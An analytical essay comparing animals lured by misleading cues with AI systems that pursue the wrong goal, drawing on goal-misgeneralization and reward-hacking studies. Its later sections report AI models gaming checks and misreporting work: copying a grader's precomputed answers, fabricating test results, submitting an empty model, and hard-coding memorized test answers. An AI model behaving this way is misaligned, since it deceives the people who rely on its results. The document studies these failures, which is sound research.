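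An electrode in the brain can provide the reward without the meal. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied hungry rats that could press a bar for food or for pleasurable brain stimulation. Some rats pressed for stimulation and neglected the food they needed. Food was within reach and the rats knew how to get it, so even an animal that learns well can act against its own fitness.

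However, food and stimulation were both available for only a limited time each day, so a rat that spent this time on stimulation couldn't eat later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a rat with food always at hand would starve itself. Hunger may also have made the stimulation more attractive. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reports that all the animals that ate when current was applied to a part of the brain that controls feeding also pressed a bar at high rates to receive the current. Depriving them of food often made them press much more. A hungry rat might normally respond to a signal from this part of the brain by eating, but pressing the bar produced the signal without providing any food.

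In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) explain drug addiction in a similar way. They describe dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, as one of the brain's proxies for value. Bursts of dopamine normally accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the behavior that led to them. Many addictive drugs act on the dopamine system directly, so the brain comes to overvalue whatever leads to the drug. A better learner might become addicted sooner. But John and colleagues point out that most people consciously restrain such impulses every day.

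### Do flexible birds survive better?

The best evidence comes from birds, and it suggests that flexible species are doing well in a world that people are changing. If learning mostly led animals into traps, these species should be doing badly. In *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*, Ducatez, Sol and colleagues (2020) measured a species' flexibility by the number of new feeding behaviors recorded in it. They searched the short notes in 204 ornithology journals from 1960 to 2018 for these behaviors, and their dataset covers 8,645 species. They found about 3,800, according to The Wildlife Society's *Innovative foraging helps birds avoid extinction*.

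Innovative bird species were less likely to be at risk of extinction, and the risk fell further as the number of recorded innovations rose. Their populations were also more likely to be stable or growing. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for other factors that might explain it, namely diet, body size, life history, breadth of habitat, migration and whether a species lives on islands. It also remained when they left out species that are officially at risk only because they have a small range.

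The measure relies on birdwatchers seeing a new behavior and publishing it. Rare birds have fewer observers, so they can seem less innovative than they are, and any comparison has to allow for how closely people watch each species. Even a comparison that accounts for every known difference between species can't prove that innovation protects them, because it shows only a correlation.

Flexibility also seems to protect birds from only some dangers. McGill Reporter's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* notes that flexibility reduced the risk from habitat change but not from invasive species or overexploitation. Daniel Sol, one of the researchers, says in McGill University's announcement that the most innovative species have longer generation times, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting. Slow breeding could therefore hide some of the benefit of flexibility where hunting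 is the main threat.

These results are only indirect evidence about divergence. A bird that can find a new food after losing its usual one may still be unable to resist an attractive food that harms it. The gannets' habit of following boats is itself a flexible way to find food. A species can also persist while many of its members make mistakes that reduce their fitness. The bird data make it unlikely that flexibility is harmful overall in changed surroundings, but they can't show whether flexible birds fall into fewer traps or just cope better with everything else.

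### How pursuing a proxy can make it worse

In the search model, the share of traps stays the same however hard the animal looks. But John and colleagues argue that pursuing a proxy can make it less reliable, which they call *proxy failure*. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared plague paid people for dead rats. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails alone. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, perhaps because people had let them go to breed, and some residents were farming rats. When the payments stopped, people released the worthless rats and the rat population surged.

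According to John and colleagues, pressure toward this kind of failure arises when a proxy determines who or what gets rewarded or selected, and when it can be raised in ways that don't serve the original goal. They expect more such ways in more complex systems, which contain more routes to the same measurement, but they acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this. The pressure doesn't always lead to failure, because other pressures can limit it. A company that rewards its staff for useless work may go bankrupt, and a male bird whose ornaments become too cumbersome may die before he can breed.

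In a reply to critics, John and colleagues distinguish between *open* and *closed* proxy failure. Failure is open when the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone pursuing it. A mayfly on a road is an example, since the mayfly's attraction to polarized light had nothing to do with why people built the road. In closed failure, pursuing the proxy makes it worse, as happened in Hanoi. The cuckoo fits closed failure well, since selection for faster calling in cuckoo chicks made calling a worse guide to the needs of the warblers' own young.

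Cuckoo chicks don't plan, so closed failure doesn't require planning. Moldoveanu, one of the critics, argues that proxy failure occurs because those who pursue a measure are more sophisticated than those who set it. John and colleagues accept that this is often true of people but point out that selection can cause the same failure in creatures with no sophistication. They add that sophistication can also reduce the harm. Athletes' organizations can ban doping, which spares everyone a harmful contest, but animals can't make such agreements.

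Nonacs disputes two of John and colleagues' animal examples. One of them is the peahen's preference for males with large, bright tails, even if those tails make the males less healthy. John and colleagues suggest that the tail may have failed as a proxy for quality. Nonacs replies that a peahen who chose a healthier, duller mate would have fewer grandchildren, because few females would want her dull sons. John and colleagues respond that the whole population would be better off without the competition over tails. Nonacs is right that the peahen isn't acting against her own fitness, because no other choice would serve her better.

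The other disputed example concerns newborn marsupials. In one case that John and colleagues cite, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13 teats. Such races favor strong forelimbs, even if growing them takes resources from the rest of the body. Nonacs objects that a newborn gains nothing by winning a teat if it dies before breeding, so selection should favor the best compromise between forelimb strength and later survival. John and colleagues answer that only relative strength matters in a race, so all the newborns could save energy if they all had weaker forelimbs. Both points can be true, because the fact that the race is wasteful for the group doesn't mean any one newborn would do better by investing less.

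*Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems* (Pernu, 2024) makes the more general criticism that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broadly we look at the system. John and colleagues quote Pernu as saying that addiction is a success from the point of view of the dopamine system. This is a difficulty for a theory that covers both rat bounties and the brain. It matters less for the animal cases, because they can all be judged by the same standard, fitness.

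### When more optimization does harm

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks under what conditions maximizing a proxy makes things worse. Neth's example can be adapted to an animal that needs both food and safety. Its fitness is the sum of the two, but it pays attention only to food. Time and energy limit what it can have, so that

2^food + 2^safety ≤ 20

and neither can fall below zero.

Suppose the animal starts with 2 units of food and 2 of safety, for a total of 4. It has some time and energy to spare, so it can raise its food to 4 without becoming less safe, and its total rises to 6. To get more food after that, it has to give up safety. If it keeps pursuing food, it ends with 4.25 units of food and no safety, so its total falls to 4.25 and it loses most of what it gained. It could have had a total of about 6.6 by balancing the two.

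Despite the waste, this animal is slightly better off than when it started. An animal that starts with 3 units of each has a total of 6, so it would end up worse off by going to the same extreme. Suppose maximizing the proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth shows that the outcome is then worse than the starting point if at least one of the neglected things starts above its minimum and every possible situation in which that thing falls to its minimum is worse than the starting point. Many wild animals probably meet this condition, because selection has already given them a workable balance between things like eating and staying safe.

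Neth's result describes where the process ends but not how quickly it gets there. An animal that searches weakly may never reach the point where more food means less safety. This supports the idea that divergence stays mild without strong optimization, at least where the harm comes from neglecting other needs. But it doesn't apply to a trap that is deadly from the start, such as a toad that can kill a quoll the first time it eats one.

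Real animals also have more than one drive, and a hungry bird will usually stop feeding when it sees a hawk. Several proxies are safer than one because each limits how far the animal will pursue the others. But as Neth notes, even a set of proxies can miss something important. The gannets presumably feel both hunger and fear, but neither is likely to stop them following a boat.

Another remedy Neth discusses is to stop pursuing a proxy when things start to get worse. This requires some sense of whether things are improving, though not an exact measurement. A planner might have this sense, but a mayfly doesn't, and a gannet would have to connect its own easy meals with its chick's condition.

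### Are smarter animals more single-minded?

In the models so far, an animal always pursues the same proxy. If smarter animals were less consistent, they might be less likely to push a proxy to an extreme. A 2023 survey used scientists' judgments to test whether intelligence and consistency are related. Four people drew up a list of 60 entries, made up of animals and other organisms, well-known humans, human institutions and machine-learning models. Five other people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence, roughly how well their behavior fitted a single, consistent set of goals. The raters had PhDs or were working toward them, had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both, and did not know the hypothesis.

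In a pilot survey, respondents on average judged smarter entities to be less coherent. This held for living creatures, organizations and machines. The researcher who ran the survey suggested that greater intelligence tends to make behavior more inconsistent and self-defeating.

The survey is weak evidence about how animals behave, because it measured the opinions of a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood that term differently. They may also have confused coherence with simplicity. A sea anemone does few things, and one goal can easily explain them all. A crow does many more, and its behavior can look disorderly to people who don't understand the reasons for it, even when it serves the crow well.

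Coherence is also different from fitness. A mayfly that keeps crossing a dark patch of road is behaving very consistently, but she still loses her eggs. An inconsistent animal might escape a trap because something distracts it. The survey proposed a more objective test for animals: measuring what share of a scarce resource, such as food or time, goes to activities with no direct link to survival or reproduction. This would come closer to measuring divergence, though researchers would have to decide whether to include play and courtship among those activities.

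Even if smarter animals are less coherent, they may have larger effects. Suppose one animal has 10 units of ability and applies 80% of them toward a goal, while another has 30 units and applies 50%. The second is less coherent but applies 15 units, compared with 8 for the first.

### Finding a trap and making one

The mayflies, quolls and penguins did not help create the conditions that harm them. How often such animals meet a trap depends mostly on what people or other species do to the animals' surroundings. A mayfly's stronger response to polarized light, for example, doesn't lead people to lay more asphalt.

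A planner can add to its own options. If it has a strong taste for sweetness, it can work out how to make something sweeter than any fruit. In the search model, this would be like raising the share of traps. With 5% traps, an animal does best by comparing 4 options, which gives an expected fitness of 0.65. If the things planners make raise the share of traps to 20%, comparing 4 options gives only 0.33, and comparing just 2 is better. Planners also choose what to make, and John and colleagues argue that pursuing a proxy tends to lead toward situations where the proxy fails, because those are often the easiest places to get more of it. In Hanoi, for example, people farmed rats for their tails because there was a bounty on them.

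This is the best reason to think that planning can make divergence worse in a way that a reflex can't. But it applies more clearly to a species than to an individual. Most people who eat too much fast food are eating something that companies designed, and John and colleagues suggest that some of those companies profit from its effects on the brain's reward system. Like the beetles with the beer bottles, these customers came across something that others had made. They also resemble a cuckoo's host, because another party gains from their mistake and keeps improving the lure.

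### Noticing a mismatch and caring about it

A planner can also discover that a proxy has stopped working before it suffers the consequences. Whether this changes its behavior depends on what it wants. The artificial sweetener aspartame activates the tongue's sweetness receptors about 200 times as strongly as ordinary sugar does, but a drink sweetened with it contains very little energy. If sweetness evolved as a sign of energy-rich food, it is an unreliable sign here. People who buy the drink usually know this and buy it for that reason, because they want the taste without the calories.

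This may help a person's health and perhaps their fitness, but only by coincidence. Contraception, the usual human example, works the same way but reduces the number of offspring. In both cases people understand the biology well enough to separate a pleasure from the result that made it useful to their ancestors. Understanding fitness better doesn't increase a person's fitness unless they also want something correlated with it.

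Primates that disarm snares probably care about the danger they have noticed, since a snare can injure or kill them and they have strong drives to avoid both. Using their intelligence to disarm snares therefore also helps their fitness. The gannets are harder to predict. If a gannet could foresee that food from the boats would leave its chick undernourished, it would have a reason to fish elsewhere only if its drive to raise the chick were stronger than its attraction to an easy meal.

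## What the animal cases show about trained AI systems

People who work on AI alignment disagree about whether a trained system has to search, as a planning animal does, for its mistakes to be dangerous. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that it doesn't. Evan Hubinger, who led the paper that introduced mesa-optimizers, thinks it probably does. Both accept that a system can pursue the wrong thing without searching, so they disagree mainly about how much harm such a system could do. Whether it would also resist correction is a separate question.

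### The red-seeking lander

Barnett imagines training an AI agent to land a simulated spacecraft on the moon. A patch of ground counts as a landing pad if it lies between two flags, and the agent gets a reward for landing on one. But every pad in training also happens to be red. What the agent learns amounts to a short list of responses:

- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
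- If it is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right at 45%.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35%.

The agent never compares possible actions. When it meets a blue pad and a crater painted red, the same three responses steer it smoothly into the crater. Better information about the ground wouldn't help, because the agent has located the red patch correctly. A mayfly that lays its eggs on a smooth black road fails in the same way.

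A spacecraft sitting safely in a crater is not a catastrophe, as Barnett admits. But the list could be much longer, and each entry could start a complicated routine, such as proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris. Some of these routines might involve search, but the fault would still lie in the list that determines which routine runs. The jumping spider *Portia* is a little like this, since it searches for a route to a destination it has picked by a simple cue.

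A commenter on Barnett's argument suggested a similar case, the ant death spiral, in which ants follow one another in a circle until they die. A colony explores through many ants that each follow simple rules, so a spiral can form without any search inside an ant. The parallel is loose because circling ants no longer get anywhere, like moths that lose control near a lamp, while the lander still flies well.

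Hubinger replied that the lander is just an optimizer whose objective depends on which entry in the list applies. Barnett answered that we could also describe a calculator as maximizing the chance of producing whatever it produces, and learn nothing about how it works. This matters in practice because a tool that inspects networks for an internal goal might find nothing in a system like the lander. Hubinger thinks a fixed list would be fairly easy to read, and worries more about systems whose objectives change as they optimize.

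Hubinger's more relevant reply was that simple examples like the lander may well exist, but a system seems to need optimization to have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk. Hubinger was "pretty uncertain" about this. Another commenter asked why humans evolved to search at all if bundles of ready-made responses would have worked as well. The commenter withdrew the question after realizing that Barnett's agent may contain routines that search, but it is still a good question about agents without such routines.

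The animal cases support Barnett's claim that divergence occurs without search. They are less useful for judging how dangerous divergence is, because most of the harm falls on the animal itself. A mayfly that loses all her eggs has failed completely by the standard of fitness, but she threatens no one else. The worry about AI is that a system will harm people, perhaps while they try to stop it.

The cuckoo chick is the best animal evidence against Hubinger's view. Without planning, it destroys its hosts' brood and gets the hosts to raise it. But selection had many generations to fit cuckoos to their hosts, and the same begging calls failed on barn swallows. An animal that searches through possible actions can get past an opponent its ancestors never met. Search therefore seems to matter most for harm that requires overcoming new opposition. It matters less for accidents, since a simple controller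 in a chemical plant could kill many people even if nobody opposed it.

### Wanting the goal and understanding it

A comment on the LessWrong post *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* separates two claims that people often confuse. The weaker claim is that a system trained on some reward won't necessarily want that reward. Every animal is an example, though most are trivial examples because they don't know what genetic fitness is. The stronger claim is that a system can fully understand the reward, know that training on it produced the system, and still not want it. The commenter thinks humans are the only example of this.

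Mayflies, moths and warblers therefore support only the weaker claim. The stronger claim is more worrying because it means making a system smarter wouldn't by itself make it want what its builders wanted. Humans show that this can happen, but a single species isn't enough to estimate how often it would.

The post discusses which species should count as the winner of evolution. By number of individuals, it is probably *Pelagibacter communis*, an ocean bacterium with about 10²⁸ members. Trees do best by mass, and algae and grasses do best by energy flow. The post identifies no measure that puts humans first, though a commenter proposed the energy a species controls, including power grids and fuel. The post raises the concern that if humans aren't evolution's main product, species with less agency may be a more relevant comparison for AI.

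The commenter who made the two claims replied that neither depends on which species won. That is right, because a single example shows that something is possible, however rare the species. The choice of species does matter when using evolution to predict how AI systems will behave. If advanced AI is a large bundle of heuristics, as some people expect, a mayfly may be a better guide than a person because its internal workings would be more like the AI's. The number of mayflies and their total mass are irrelevant to that comparison.

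### Is evolution enough like training?

Quintin Pope thinks evolution offers no lessons for AI. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly argues against the forecast that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of alignment, as human abilities leapt ahead of anything evolution had built directly.

Pope argues that humans leapt ahead because culture passes on some of what each generation learns, while in other animals all of it is lost at death. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI training doesn't discard learning on a comparable scale, so a system has no similar gain to make by retaining it.

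Pope argues that to repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal makes no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process gets, and let it run unsupervised. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fits landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn nothing from this.

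In the discussion that followed, Pope added two points about divergence. First, evolution can't reward fitness itself, because nobody can measure an animal's fitness until its descendants have lived. It has to reward things that usually come earlier, such as sex, whereas developers can put much more of what they want into the reward. Second, each person's brain learns its behavior afresh in the modern world, so comparing us with our ancestors compares two different training runs, rather than one trained system before and after its surroundings change.

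A commenter expected the same failures even if evolution had selected behavior directly, without an inner learner. They reasoned that complicated training data contain many proxies that fit, most of which will fail in other situations. The commenter argued that evolution is evidence that neural networks may not favor the right proxy, unless there is some reason to think they do. Pope replied that what a learning process favors depends mainly on how its parameters translate into behavior, and that this translation is very different in genomes and neural networks.

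Pope's point about fresh training doesn't apply to animals that barely plan. A turtle hatchling crawling inland toward a hotel has learned nothing on that beach. It uses an inherited response where it fails. The same is true of an incubator-hatched gull chick that pecks at a red rod. These cases are closer than the human one to a network trained in one setting and tested in another. They also meet the commenter's condition, because selection acted on something very near the behavior itself.

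Pope's other objection still stands. Turtle genes and neural networks may favor different kinds of proxy, and studying turtles cannot show us which kinds a network will favor. Developers can also correct a system while it is running, which evolution cannot do for a hatchling. The animal cases make divergence in AI plausible, but finding out how often it happens requires experiments on AI.

### Did evolution succeed with humans?

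Jacob Cannell accepts the comparison with evolution but draws the opposite lesson. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence tended to turn creatures against their own reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that stopped breeding. The human population grew enormously even though people invented contraception.

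Critics replied that selection favors genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. One gave the example of a gene that slightly helps its carriers but harms the whole species. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a share p of the population carries the gene. Animals without it leave 1.1 − 0.2p descendants on average, and carriers leave 5% more, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5% each generation. Once every animal has the gene, they leave an average of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 descendants, so selection has spread a gene that makes the population shrink.

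The critics added that many people know they could have more children than they do. Cannell considers the choice of measure a quibble, because humans are a success by any reasonable measure. Cannell also argues that selection works between groups and species as well as within them, but the critic who gave the example thinks nearly all selection happens within them.

The two sides are mostly measuring different things. Cannell looks at whether the population does well, while the critics look at whether individuals take their best option. A species can grow while many of its members pass up chances to reproduce, just as reed warblers persist although some pairs raise nothing but a cuckoo. The size of the human population is therefore evidence that divergence hasn't been ruinous so far, but it doesn't show that divergence is absent. It is also weak evidence about the future, because humans could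 observe their own success only if their intelligence hadn't already driven them extinct, a difficulty Cannell partly acknowledges.

### Wrong goals in simple agents

Experimenters can train an AI system, change one thing about its environment and observe how it behaves. The classic case is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, which used a video game called CoinRun. The agents received a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles but ignored the coin and went to the end, as *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, where a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what it was trained for. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*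 (2025) uses the game to show that specifying a goal correctly does not guarantee that a system will pursue it.

In another game, agents collect keys to open chests. Agents trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys still collected every key on levels with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a version in which at most three chests were within reach, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably overvaluing them. The researchers also scored their agents on the wrong goal, which they had never rewarded. The results suggest that agents scored low on the intended goal because they were competently pursuing the wrong one, not because they were clumsy.

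These agents are the closest match to the mayfly. The experiments don't show whether the networks compared possible routes or just reacted to the screen, and the mistake would look the same either way. The results confirm, with modern training methods, that divergence can occur in a system that is competent and quite simple, as the animal cases suggest. Because missing a coin harms nobody, the experiments provide little evidence about how harmful divergence can get.

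Two other experiments from 2022 varied optimization more directly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt gave agents slightly wrong rewards in simulated tasks such as traffic control. More capable agents often scored higher on the wrong reward and lower on the right one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had language models optimize a learned stand-in for human judgment. The score they treated as true rose and then fell as optimization continued. One of their methods generated n answers and kept the one the stand-in rated highest, much as the animal in the search model compares n options and takes the one with the strongest cue.

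### Does reward hacking grow with capability?

Most recent experiments concern *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose, as people in Hanoi did when they farmed rats to collect a bounty on rat tails. These experiments have had mixed results.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models realistic computing tasks that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one task, the model had to pick out certain records from a 50-megabyte log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 found the grading system's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a small statistical model, but it made up plausible test results and handed in an empty file as the model. Among systems whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of exploits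 came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient.

Each task also had a hard version with more data, tighter limits and more checks, but the same shortcuts. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
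| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Capability alone doesn't determine how often a model exploits shortcuts, because the two models that solved the most tasks are near opposite ends of the range. The kind of training matters more. DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training. After that, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. R1-Zero exploited shortcuts about 23 times as often as V3. But R1-Zero also reasons at length before it answers, so the two models differ in both kinds of optimization seen in the animal cases, which are how strongly training selected for reward and how much the system searches when it acts. Thaman also notes that other details of the two models' later training differed.

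*Countdown-Code* (2026) follows single models through training, which makes it better evidence about reinforcement learning. On a set of programming problems outside the training tasks, one model gave exploit-like solutions 3% of the time after learning from examples and 17% of the time after reinforcement learning. A model specialized in coding went from 4% before either stage to 41% after both. Larger models and those specialized in coding were the most susceptible.

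*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in its coding tasks, visible hacking appeared only above a certain model size, and only in models that also showed, under direct questioning, some grasp of what the automatic checker would accept and how to exploit it. Mayflies diverge without knowing what a road is, and the CoinRun agent did so without needing to know how it was scored. Very simple systems may therefore be incapable of this form of divergence, which supports Hubinger's side of the argument.

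Other experiments found less hacking in larger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Hacking was also rarer with a better-designed reward. The lowest hacking rate, from the largest model with the better reward and clean data, was still 11.9%.

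*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents write 30 substantial programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the same features, as a real user would. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed many more of the hidden tests than stronger ones did. *SpecBench* calls the difference between a model's two pass rates the reward hacking gap, and every model had one.

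Some of this gap is incompetence. An agent that gets each feature working but can't make them work together may have tried to do the job properly. In other cases the cheating was obvious, as with a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to memorized tests. The finding that stronger models hack less therefore partly reflects their better programming.

The same experiment comes close to varying only search strength, which no comparison of animal species can do. Zhao and colleagues had the same agents keep revising their programs and measured the gap after each step. More search did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the process under two of the three search strategies and stayed fairly flat under the third, and the worst cases often got worse. This fits the search model, in which looking at more options helps or harms depending on how many of the attractive ones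 are traps.

Task size had a stronger effect. The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores was 21 percentage points on programs of under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 on those over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and none of the hidden ones. By the builders' real standard, a loss can therefore be total, as it is for a mayfly that lays its eggs on a road. Line count explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, so many long programs turned out well.

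Most of these results fit Thaman's explanation that a system takes a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to find than an honest solution. Honest work is easier for a stronger model, so it may cheat less on the same task. But it can also find new shortcuts, and people give it harder tasks. All 13 models Thaman tested exploited shortcuts more on the hard versions, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. If this explanation is right, whether reward hacking grows with capability depends on which grows faster, the model's ability or the difficulty of its tasks.

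### Consistent and inconsistent failure

A system may also fail because it doesn't consistently pursue anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes follow no pattern.

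Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. The Brier score, one of three error measures the researchers used, assigns 0 to a right answer and 2 to a wrong one.

| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A half the time, otherwise B, C or D at random | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 67% |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D at random | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 93% |

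The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure describes what the errors are like and ignores how many there are.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all models from 2025, on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Long attempts at a question were also much more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions lead to longer reasoning can't fully explain the rise. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, as expected, but this is seldom possible for an agent whose actions can't be undone.

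Model size had no uniform effect. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so, though this trend was noisy.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues tried to create something like a mesa-optimizer. They wrote a simple program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical function, and trained networks of different sizes to imitate it. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

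*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that this conclusion depends on a misleading use of the word "incoherent". A superhuman system that almost never erred could still score as highly incoherent if its few errors were random, and a rock would score as perfectly coherent. Small networks in the valley experiment had a large bias because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence of what a capable system would pursue. The critique also disputes the paper's reading of the results on size, arguing that in most experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones.

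In a reply, the research team accepted part of this. They agreed that "coherence" had confused readers, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact term, and conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. In their summary, they now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and the effect of long reasoning as the most robust finding.

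That finding looks sound, but it concerns how systems fail, not how much harm they do. It also leaves the mayfly's kind of failure largely untested. When a mayfly flies back to black plastic each time someone moves her, her error is nearly all bias. The tasks Hägele and colleagues used had clear right answers and no change of surroundings like the one that misleads her, whereas the CoinRun test was designed around such a change. Hägele and colleagues expect bias to dominate where the training objective itself is wrong, so they want more work on reward hacking.

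### Are larger models harder to correct?

The easiest correction is to remove the opportunity. When Thaman hid the grading files, checked each step and protected the scoring programs, exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, and the models solved about as many tasks as before. These measures don't change the models themselves, just as shielding a street lamp doesn't change the moths. Thaman expects such protection to work less well as models get better at finding subtle openings.

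The effect of changing the model itself is harder to judge. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* reports that training a model to follow instructions seemed to strengthen its knowledge of how to exploit a checker, while safety training partly stopped it from acting on that knowledge. A model that behaves well after safety training may therefore still know how to cheat.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that size can matter. Consistency training uses a model's own outputs to make its behavior more uniform. The researchers applied it to models with known faults, including reward hacking. In models with 7 billion to 20 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. In models with 70 billion parameters, it never reduced reward hacking, which rose by an average of 23%. The researchers suspect that larger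 models carry out these strategies more coherently, which makes them more stable when training disturbs them.

The larger models did improve on two other faults, and the researchers ran only ten tests per fault at that size. Consistency training also isn't designed to remove bad habits, so its failure here doesn't mean that a method aimed at reward hacking would fail too. There is no sign that the models were trying to protect their habits, and the mayflies that returned to the black plastic weren't resisting the experimenters either.
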